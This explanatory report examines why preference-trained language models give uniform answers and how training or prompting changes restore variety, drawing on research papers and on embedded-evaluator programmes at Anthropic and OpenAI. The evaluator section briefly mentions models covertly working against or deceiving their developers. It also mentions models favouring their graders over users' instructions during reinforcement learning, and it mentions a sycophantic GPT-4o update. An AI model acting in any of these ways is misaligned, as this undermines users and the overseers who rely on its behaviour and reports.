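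Janus, a pseudonymous researcher then working at Conjecture, noticed that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 gave almost the same reply every time to odd questions such as "Are bugs real?", saying that there was no one answer. According to Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), the model often gave its next token a probability above 99%, even at a temperature of 1. When Janus rewrote a sentence in the middle of a reply, the model continued from the new words but still ended with the same sentence, saying that the matter was up to each individual. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text became nonsense without first becoming usefully varied.

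OpenAI's base model davinci gave much more varied replies than text-davinci-002, so the later training seemed to be responsible for the uniformity. Janus first suspected that text-davinci-002 had learned a stock reply to controversial questions. But the model also kept ending a story about a chatbot's lawyer with the narrator leaving, and its training data was unlikely to contain many stories like that.

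Janus concluded that RLHF had caused text-davinci-002's odd behaviour and said so in the post's title. This was plausible in theory because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate probability on a few answers, while training to predict text rewards a model for staying uncertain when the text could go several ways. Many people also assumed that OpenAI had trained the model with RLHF. Janus talked to dozens of people over several months about its odd behaviour "due to RLHF", and nobody objected.

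Several credible sources then told Janus that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model. Janus changed the title and added a correction, but kept the observations because they did not depend on the name of the method. The comparison with davinci was still evidence that later training had made the model repetitive, but no longer evidence about RLHF.

The correction did not rule out the raters' influence, however. OpenAI had already noted that the InstructGPT models in its developer interface used the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different" training method. If that method was fine-tuning on highly rated samples, as Conjecture's later comparison of OpenAI models described it, text-davinci-002 still learned from people's preferences. Its training would resemble one round of the loop that Ferbach and colleagues analysed, in which each model imitates the outputs people picked.

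Janus's post also includes a case where the cause is known. OpenAI trained a summarisation model too hard against a reward model, and the summaries all followed one template, including misspellings such as "postponees". Outsiders can attribute that template to the reward model because OpenAI published the details of the experiment.

### One measurement and three unknowns

The amplification formula shows why the answers alone are not enough. It predicts how often the trained model tells story A (q) from the reference model's share (s), the share of raters who prefer A (p) and β. An outsider who asks for a story 1,000 times and gets story A 980 times knows q to within about a percentage point. But many combinations of the other three numbers would give the same result:

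| Reference model's share of A (s) | Raters who prefer A (p) | β | Trained model's share of A (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.1 | 98% |
| 50% | 80% | 0.34 | 98% |
| 89% | 55% | 0.1 | 98% |
| 98% | 50% | any value | 98% |

In the bottom row, the raters had no preference, and the model's outputs were already uniform before the raters compared any of them. In the top row, preference training caused all of the uniformity.

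An outsider could measure s from a checkpoint saved just before preference training. If s were 50%, the outsider would know that preference training had made the outputs uniform, but not whether it took a modest majority or a large one. A 60/40 split at β = 0.1 has about the same effect as an 80/20 split at β = 0.34. To tell these apart, the outsider would need either the votes or β, and would still have to assume that training had reached its best solution.

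The votes also don't show why an answer won. Story A might get 60% of the votes because raters like it, because their instructions favour it, or because an AI judge produced most of the labels. Some causes of uniform answers, such as a system prompt, act after training. The table lists five possible causes, with the clue each might leave and the records that would most help identify it.

| Possible cause | What an outsider might see | Records that would help settle it |
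|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative raters | The wider public prefers other answers | Rater demographics linked to raw votes |
| Written guidelines | The answer fits a published rule | The instructions raters received, with dates |
| System prompt | The answer is common in the app but rare through the developer interface | The full system prompt |
| Pretraining text | Other developers' base models favour the same answer | The company's own base-model checkpoint |
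| AI judge | The suspected judge model prefers the same answer | The judge's instructions and labels, and the weight of each training signal |

The clues in the middle column are all fairly weak. Zhang and colleagues found that people in five countries differed more in their values than the models did, which could mean that the companies' raters were unusual, or that ordinary raters never saw a religious reply to choose. If other companies' base models favour the same metaphor, they may have picked it up from chatbot answers on the web, in which case earlier preference training would be part of the cause.

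The system prompt is the easiest part to test where outsiders can leave it out through the developer interface. If the uniform answer persists without the prompt, the prompt isn't necessary to produce it. The prompt could still contribute to the answer in the app, and the company might add other instructions that outsiders can't see.

Several causes may also act together. A company that wants balanced answers to political questions might tell its raters to prefer them, give an AI judge the same rule, and repeat it in the system prompt. Any one of these could be enough to make the answers uniform, so removing one might change nothing.

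An outsider needs both the raters' votes and the reward model's scores to tell a real preference from an error in learning it. If raters split evenly between two stories but the reward model scored one much higher, the imbalance must have arisen after the votes were cast.

### What companies disclose about feedback

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe at length how the companies want their models to behave. Outsiders can use them to check whether a company intended a particular answer. If a model lists arguments on both sides of the abortion debate and its specification asks for that, there is little reason to attribute the answer to the raters' preferences. The documents are less useful for story requests, because thousands of different stories would comply and the raters' unstated preferences decide among them. Post-mortems give more detail about training, but companies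 write them after something has gone wrong. OpenAI's account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update disclosed that user clicks had become a reward signal, but not how much weight they had.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, is the broadest measure of disclosure. Its first edition, in 2023, included indicators for where data workers lived, what they earned and what instructions they received. The ten developers it covered met an average of 17% of the indicators about this labour. Across all subjects, the average score rose to 58 out of 100 in 2024, then fell to 40 in the 2025 edition, which found companies especially secretive about training data. Changes in the indicators and in the companies covered may explain some of that fall. The overall score is also a poor measure of openness about preference data, since a company can do well on other subjects without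 releasing any of that data.

The share of feedback that comes from AI is as hard to find for current commercial models as the details of rater selection that Chalkidis looked for. Anthropic did publish the figures for an older research project, in its 2022 paper on Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges answers against written principles. Anthropic trained on about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness and about 183,000 AI comparisons for harmlessness, so AI supplied 57% of the comparisons.

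That figure can't be assumed to apply to Claude today, and even an up-to-date one would be hard to interpret. A small set of human votes could affect the model more than a large set of AI labels if the developer gave it more weight or used it for the most common requests. An AI judge may also have learned its preferences from human raters. In that case, a company could report that 90% of its labels came from AI even though most of the preferences behind those labels came indirectly from a few dozen people.

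### Substitutes for the missing records

Outsiders can partly get around this by studying public models and data. Model families such as Olmo come closest to a fully public pipeline, but a commercial developer may use a smaller β, more rounds of training or different data. Olmo 3's preference data also reveals little about human raters because it was largely labelled by AI. Many other open-weight releases include only the finished model and perhaps the base model. Comparing those two shows only the combined effect of all the training between them.

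Public preference datasets such as PRISM and Community Alignment record who the raters were, so researchers can compare the preferences of different groups, but they can't check whether a company's own raters share those preferences. The tastes in public datasets also conflict, so someone trying to explain a chatbot's style could pick whichever dataset fits, such as PRISM for a formal commercial chatbot or LMArena for a chatty one. HH-RLHF came from a leading company, Anthropic, but it is several years old, and its raters may have little in common with the people or models that judge Claude now.

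With an open reward model, anyone can score a thousand stories and see whether those with lighthouses score higher. This tests that model directly but is a poor guide to a closed one, because reward models built for the same purpose can behave very differently, as Guo and colleagues found with images. Even if a company's reward model ranked the stories in the same order, its effect on training would depend on how far apart the scores were and on β.

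Repeated querying is the only one of these methods that tests the commercial system itself. It can show that a model's answers are uniform, and sometimes that they became more so after an update. In 2022 Janus could also compare a tuned model with a base model, davinci, because OpenAI offered both through the same interface and displayed token probabilities. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat that comparison for GPT-4o, whose base model is not public. Even with a base model available, Janus could not tell which training method had caused the difference.

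### What embedded evaluators can see

Since October 2026, a few outsiders have had some access to the companies' internal records. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that companies embed evaluators to help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such arrangement, with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models.

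Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. Anthropic does not pay METR for the work and can't veto its reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may then tell readers whether it thinks the redaction was justified.

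Such broad access might include raters' votes and instructions, but the announcement does not promise that. METR's task is to assess risks, such as a model deceiving its developers, so it has little reason to measure how uniform the model's outputs are.

Redactions could also limit what METR published about training data. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. A company could redact preference data for the same reason. Readers might then learn that METR considered the raters unrepresentative, but not who the raters were.

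OpenAI began a more limited programme in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the scope of three of them. Transluce gives the terms of its pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | Subject | Access described |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of training interventions |
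| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, outputs from training and evaluation, monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture problems such as deception | Selected models and tests, transcripts, safety documents |

Uniformity is not among these subjects. Preference pairs could fall under "training and evaluation data" in OpenAI's general list of what assessors may receive, or under Apollo's "relevant training data". But the scopes do not mention rater demographics, instructions or votes, and the assessors would need a reason to ask for them.

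Apollo Research may have the best outside view of a closed RLHF pipeline, because it is investigating what training gives models an incentive to do. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier work with OpenAI in which models increasingly favoured their graders' preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning went on. Follow-up work could examine the graders as well as the models.

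The terms also restrict what the assessors can report. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that most raters lived in one country, Apollo might have to leave that out. It could disclose that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, and Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. It can request more records and will publish which requests OpenAI refused, but it can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally.

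NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought OpenAI's programme fell far short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz agrees that it breaks the promise but welcomes it as a voluntary step with credible partners. Anthropic's arrangement with METR goes further, but Gyges argues that METR is too small and too socially close to Anthropic to be a real check, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has.

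These objections are serious if the evaluators have to judge whether a company is behaving safely. They matter less for a factual question, such as what share of preference labels came from AI, because a small team with access to the right database could count the labels. But a team without legal authority can't force a company to give it that access.

### Reasons for secrecy

Anthropic explains that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive, including information about training. For preference data, the commercial argument is much stronger than the misuse argument. Preference pairs are expensive to collect, and a competitor could train on them directly. Detailed rater instructions would also save a competitor months of trial and error.

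This argument doesn't justify keeping everything secret. A competitor would gain very little from learning that 30% of a company's raters were under 25, or that AI supplied 70% of the labels. OpenAI published demographic details of its InstructGPT contractors in 2022, along with its labelling instructions.

Privacy is a better reason to withhold user feedback, because a thumbs-down is attached to a conversation that may contain medical details or a family argument. Removing the user's name may not be enough if the conversation identifies them. But researchers don't always need to read the conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed studies of real usage. Anthropic collected the data with a privacy-preserving tool, and the researchers analysed the aggregate results.

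That pilot covered what people use Claude for, not which answers they prefer. A similar study of feedback could report how often users in each age group or country clicked thumbs-up on a type of answer, leaving out groups so small that individuals could be identified. But the researchers would have to trust the company to run the analysis correctly, and the company may not know much about the people who clicked.

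Publishing the exact weight of each signal could also help people manipulate the model. If people knew that thumbs-up clicks strongly affected political answers, an organised group could click in bulk to shift those answers. A company could reduce this risk by publishing the weights after it retires a model, or by showing them only to embedded evaluators. The company would find it harder to justify withholding how it recruited raters, since outsiders can't use that information to add votes.

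Apollo Research makes a more general case for access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that tests of a finished model can miss problems that arise earlier in development, and that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo carries out embedded evaluations, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the case of text-davinci-002 supports its point. Janus tested the finished model thoroughly and described its behaviour accurately, but had to learn from people with inside knowledge that OpenAI had not used RLHF to train it.

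## What happens when the training or the prompt is changed?

Researchers who can't see a company's records can still change how they train an open model, or how they prompt a closed one, and check whether the answers become more varied. Such a change can both reduce uniformity and test its cause, but some changes would add variety whatever the cause, so their success doesn't reveal it. It therefore helps to identify whether a change affects who votes, what they favour, or how strongly training amplifies their votes.

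### Soft Preference Learning

Slocum and colleagues designed Soft Preference Learning to set separate strengths for the two parts of the KL penalty, which reward variety and closeness to the reference model. The model maximises

E[r(x, y)] + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

Here α sets the reward for entropy, or variety, and β sets the penalty for straying from the reference model. Making α equal to β gives standard RLHF. With only two possible answers, the best solution is

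q / (1 − q) = (s / (1 − s))^(β/α) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/α)

As before, s is the reference model's share of answer A, p is the share of raters who prefer A, and q is the trained model's share. The exponent on the raters' odds is now 1/α, so a developer can keep β small without exaggerating the majority's lead. If the reference model gives both answers equally often, a 60/40 split among raters becomes 98/2 in the trained model's answers at α = 0.1, 88/12 at α = 0.2 and 69/31 at α = 0.5, and stays 60/40 at α = 1.

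Standard RLHF with β = 1 would do the same in this case, but it would also keep any bias the reference model has toward one answer. In an earlier example, the reference model gave answer A 99% of the time although 60% of raters preferred B, and B's share after training at β = 1 was only 1.5%. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, B's share would be about 49%. It would reach 60% only at β = 0, which would remove the reference model's protection against nonsense.

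Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on the HH-RLHF preference pairs, keeping β at 0.1 and raising α from 0.1 to 1.1. They compared this with raising the sampling temperature of a DPO model, a simpler way to get variety. A higher temperature makes unlikely words more common at every step, and in a long answer one bad word can ruin the rest. A higher α instead evens out the probabilities of whole answers without changing their order.

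Their two-sentence stories about a doctor illustrate the difference. At a temperature of 1.4, one of the DPO model's stories turned into fragments of computer code. With α set to twice β, one story had Dr. Alanna telling her mother about a cancer diagnosis, and another had Dr. Emma Hughes at her younger sister's bedside. The second story also mentioned someone called Brenden without explaining who he was.

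Soft Preference Learning offered a better trade-off between variety and quality than a higher temperature in all nine combinations of three variety measures and three quality measures. In six of them, it also beat more careful sampling methods such as min-p. Quality still fell as variety rose, and the best results came from values of α between standard training and α = 1.

The drawback of more variety is clearest in mathematics, where Slocum and colleagues trained another Mistral model on a different preference dataset. On easy school problems, standard DPO solved 34% at the first attempt, while a model with α just 10% above β solved 24%. On hard problems with 128 attempts each, DPO solved 49% and the more varied model solved 58%, but a model with α 20% above β solved 43%. More variety can therefore help a user who can check many attempts, but it makes a single attempt less likely to be correct.

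These experiments are good evidence that the training objective affects variety, because the preference pairs stayed the same while α changed. They are weaker evidence about what made the outputs uniform. Raising α also evens out the reference model's probabilities, so it would add variety even if supervised fine-tuning had caused all the repetition. The experiments also didn't measure whether the model's answers matched the raters' votes. HH-RLHF has only one rater per prompt, so its data can't show how a wider group would have split.

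Soft Preference Learning changes only how training amplifies votes. If the raters are unrepresentative, a model trained at α = 1 will reproduce their split.

### Diverse Preference Optimization

Another approach is to change which answers training favours. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivPO, which starts with a pool of answers to one prompt, scored by a reward model. Standard DPO would often use the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. DivPO instead uses the rarest answer among those scoring near the top as the preferred one, and the most common answer among those scoring near the bottom as the rejected one.

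If the top band contained four stories about lighthouses and one about a beekeeper, the beekeeper story would become the preferred answer, even if a lighthouse story had scored slightly higher. The developer sets the width of the bands, ρ, as a share of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. At ρ = 0, the method is standard DPO. A "rare" answer can be one to which the model assigns a low probability, one with unusual words, or one that an AI judge rates as most different from the others.

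In the first experiment, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct generated a fictional person 10,000 times, giving a first name, city of birth and occupation. After DPO with fresh answers generated throughout training, the number of distinct names, cities or occupations averaged 8.5% of the number of valid outputs. After DivPO, it averaged 54.1%. The "45.6% more diverse" in the paper's abstract is the difference in percentage points; the share was more than six times as high after DivPO.

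Preference training can reduce the variety of outputs even when no rater has expressed a preference about their content. In the DPO experiment, the reward was 1 for a correctly formatted answer and 0 for any other, so it did not favor particular names or cities. Before training, about 4,550 valid outputs contained an average of roughly 1,100 distinct values per attribute. After training, nearly 10,000 valid outputs contained an average of only about 850.

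In the second experiment, the model listed five words that could appear in a story with a given title. At ρ = 30%, the DivPO model's lists were 74.6% more varied than the DPO model's but scored 6.4% lower on quality. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists from the DPO model contained 31 different words, and "witness" appeared 11 times. The DivPO model's lists contained 58.

The gain was smaller for full stories. When Lanchantin and colleagues used the lists as prompts for one-paragraph stories, stories from the DivPO lists had 15% more distinct words than stories from the DPO lists, and 6% more than stories from the original Llama model's lists. The original model wrote all these stories, so the experiment doesn't show that a DivPO model would write more varied stories itself.

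DivPO can counteract a lean towards typical answers without developers having to identify it first. Unlike a rule against a particular stereotype, it would treat lighthouses as common even if no developer had thought about them. But the reward model's scores still determine which answers are good enough to prefer. If the pooled raters dislike a minority's favourite answer, it will score too low to be preferred, however rare it is.

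Other methods also reward variety during training. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes Spectrum Tuning, which trains on many valid answers, and CRPO, which rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness.

### Verbalized Sampling

Verbalized Sampling needs no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, for example, instead of just one joke. Zhang, Yu and colleagues, who proposed the method along with their theory of typicality bias, argue that a trained model tends to give the most typical response to any prompt. When the prompt asks for one joke, that response is a particular joke, but when it asks for five with probabilities, the most typical response is a varied set.

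They tested this on several commercial and open models, with 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes. For each prompt, they collected 30 answers in batches of five, so most pairs of answers came from different batches. They measured diversity as one minus the average embedding similarity between pairs.

| Task | One answer at a time | Plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
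| Poems | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% |
| Stories | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.7% |
| Jokes | 30.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% |

Verbalized Sampling increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, but asking for a plain list without probabilities provided 59% to 89% of that gain. Human judges saw a larger benefit from the probabilities in stories. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated the variety of stories at 2.74 for single requests, 2.76 for plain lists and 3.06 for Verbalized Sampling. For jokes, the plain list accounted for nearly all of the improvement.

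Asking a model to give probabilities with its answers may not help someone who just wants as many different answers as possible. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) asked models for up to 100 answers to simple questions. Also asking for probabilities raised the share of possible answers covered from 92% to 94% for a small Llama model, but lowered it from 93% to 87% for GPT-4o.

Asking for probabilities is more useful when some answers should be more common than others. A list of all 50 US states names each one once, so it can't show which states a model would mention most. Zhang, Yu and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's answers with an estimate of the frequencies it had learned in pretraining. The KL divergence from that estimate (lower is closer) was 0.54 for single requests, 0.44 for a plain list and 0.14 for Verbalized Sampling.

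Changing the wording helps less if the prompt still asks for one answer at a time. Schaeffer and colleagues' new wordings made the most common metaphors less frequent but may not have added many ideas. Jang and colleagues tried seven changes to a prompt that asked GPT-4o for one random choice, including telling the model about its bias and giving it a step-by-step method. The average error was 0.52 with the original prompt and never fell below 0.43 with any of the changes. When the researchers told the model not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls. Similarly, training against a stereotype can make its opposite the new default.

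### Is the variety suppressed or erased?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured diversity in Tülu 3 70B, which has public checkpoints. The base model's diversity was 22.5%. After DPO, it was 5.3% with ordinary prompts and about 15% with Verbalized Sampling, which suggests that training had not erased the model's ability to give other answers.

The researchers describe this as recovering 66.8% of the base model's diversity, but that figure is the total diversity reached with Verbalized Sampling, as a share of the base model's. Ordinary prompts already reached 24%, so the method recovered only a little over half of what had been lost. Some of the remaining gap may be rambling or off-topic text that isn't worth recovering.

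This is good evidence that training had suppressed much of the variety without erasing it, but it doesn't show that raters' typicality bias was responsible. Writing several answers at once could add variety, as in negatively correlated sampling, regardless of what had made the single answers uniform.

Jang and colleagues' prompt, which asks a model to describe a whole distribution, works much like Verbalized Sampling and did about as well on 100 survey questions. But their Mistral results suggest that the problem both prompts avoid can also arise without RLHF.

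In another experiment, Jang and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and varied the amount of supervised fine-tuning in OLMo-2. They calculated how fine-tuning had changed the model's weights, then added different amounts of that change to the base model. Adding 125% of the change raised the error in random choices to 0.41, from 0.32 at 100%, which is further evidence that supervised fine-tuning itself suppresses variety.

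Verbalized Sampling does not change the raters, their tastes or how training amplifies their votes. It works around the resulting uniformity, and only when a user or company adds its instruction to the prompt.

### When is uniformity a fault?

More variety isn't always an improvement. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), which studies tasks where a program checks the answers, warns that an alternative solution can be risky or costly even if it passes the check.

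The content of an answer to a factual question should usually stay the same. Anyone who asks for the correct dose of a medicine should get the same number, although a nurse and a patient may need different explanations.

Variety in safety refusals can be dangerous. If a model refuses to explain how to make a poison 98% of the time, someone who asks 50 times has about a 64% chance of getting an explanation. Rewarding entropy on every prompt could weaken refusals. Under the Soft Preference Learning formula, a model that would refuse 99.99% of the time after standard training would refuse only about 99% with α at twice β. A developer would need to exclude such prompts or reward refusals more strongly. Verbalized Sampling may carry less risk, since Zhang, Yu and colleagues report that it did not reduce safety or factual accuracy.

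Contested opinions are harder to handle. A model could answer questions about abortion by drawing an opinion at random in proportion to public support. Its answers would together represent the public, but each user would get only one side's view, chosen by chance. Giving every user the same summary of the main positions would be more uniform and probably more useful, but the summary would be at fault if it left out positions that many people hold.

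Uniformity is hardest to justify in stories. Replacing a lighthouse keeper with a beekeeper introduces no factual error and puts nobody at risk, and readers who keep getting stories about a character named Elias have good reason to want a different character.

### Personalised preferences

A model given information about which users want concise explanations could in principle satisfy everyone, not just the majority. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that pooled training serves an "average user" who may not exist. A developer could put a user's preferences in the prompt, store a small set of extra weights for each user, or train a reward model with shared and personal parts. Gârbacea cites improvements of 15 to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised tasks.

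Describing the user in the prompt may not be enough to restore variety. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) compared two ways of making a model answer survey questions as a member of a group, such as Germans or people over 30: describing the group in the prompt, and using OpinionGPT, which has a separately trained module for each group. With the description, the model gave the same answer every time to an average of about 10 questions, compared with 10 when it had no description. OpinionGPT gave the same answer every time to an average of 2.5 questions.

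Personalisation changes whose preferences count for each user, but training still amplifies those preferences. Suppose someone chooses lighthouse stories over others 60% of the time. A personal model trained on those choices at β = 0.1 could put a lighthouse in 98% of that person's stories. Each person might then get the same story repeatedly, even though the stories would differ between people.

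Personalizing a model also brings new risks. A model with information about someone's fears and values could produce the arguments most likely to manipulate them. It might also show people only views they already hold, or infer their politics or health from harmless-looking preferences. People's tastes change partly through encountering things they didn't ask for, so a model that fits their current tastes too closely could keep those tastes from changing.

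Gârbacea responds that pooled models influence people too, and cites research in which extensive use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. The paper proposes that users be able to personalise style, tone and level of detail, that sensitive or value-laden topics require safeguards, and that factual accuracy and safety stay the same for everyone. Some requests fall into more than one of these categories. For example, a reply that draws on a grieving user's faith involves both tone and values.

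### Choosing a voting rule

When a model serves many people, its developer needs some way to combine their preferences. Standard RLHF in effect combines them with a Borda count, though few developers would say they had chosen one. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should choose the rule openly, using the theory of collective decisions.

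The choice of voting rule can determine the result even when the votes stay the same. In one example, 23 voters rank options A, B and C. The Borda count picks C because few voters rank it last. Instant runoff eliminates C because it has the fewest first-place votes, and then picks A by 12 votes to 11. A third rule, ranked pairs, picks B.

Conitzer and colleagues suggest having a jury rank the answers to each prompt, then training the reward model on a combined ranking. Alternatively, a model could predict how people with different characteristics would rate an answer, and the developer could combine the predictions for a representative sample of everyone affected. This second method could correct for an unrepresentative group of raters if the group included enough people of each kind to make the predictions accurate.

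A fairer rule doesn't necessarily make outputs more varied. If it still produces a single score for each answer, reinforcement learning can make the new winner just as dominant as the old one. To deal with amplification, the rule has to return more than one winner. It could return a probability for each answer, or pick several answers for the model to present as a list.

Voters may also try to game the rule. Suppose three people rate an answer 3, 6 and 6, for an average of 5. The first person can lower the average to 4 by giving a 0 instead. If the developer uses the median, the result is 6 either way.

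Where groups disagree strongly, Conitzer and colleagues also consider building a separate model for each group. Minorities would then not have to accept the majority's choice, but this approach could divide people unnecessarily and create AI systems with conflicting goals.

### What are raters for?

A developer's reason for asking people to rate answers determines whether it should count votes at all. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the model should behave. Each role calls for different raters and a different response to disagreement.

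| Role | Whom to recruit | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers | People who judge as the designers would | Mostly noise |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Mostly error |
| Evidence about a community's views | Usually a representative sample | Part of the finding |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | A conflict to settle fairly |

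On this view, turning a 60/40 vote into a 98/2 split isn't always a mistake. If raters are helping identify the correct dose of a medicine, amplifying the majority can remove errors. If they are showing whether a community finds a word offensive, amplification destroys the information that the community is split 60/40. If they have the authority to decide, majority rule is a common starting point, but Coyne notes that it needs a moral defence, especially when the same minority keeps losing.

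Problems arise when developers confuse whose standards raters are meant to apply. A company that wants to learn a community's standards defeats its own purpose if it removes raters who disagree with its staff. Vague instructions can cause the same confusion. OpenAI told its InstructGPT contractors to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which left open whether they should apply the company's standards, their community's or their own.

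Coyne recommends a separate process for each kind of judgement. Designers can mostly decide questions of style, but representatives of the public should help decide whether a model takes a stance on a political controversy. By this reasoning, a company doesn't need a public mandate to stop its model from writing about lighthouses and make its stories more varied, but it would still need a training method that does this.

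Separate processes would still have to feed into one model. If experts consider an answer accurate and a representative panel considers it offensive, the developer has to decide how much weight to give each judgement. Coyne leaves open whether the designers, the evidence or the public should settle that.
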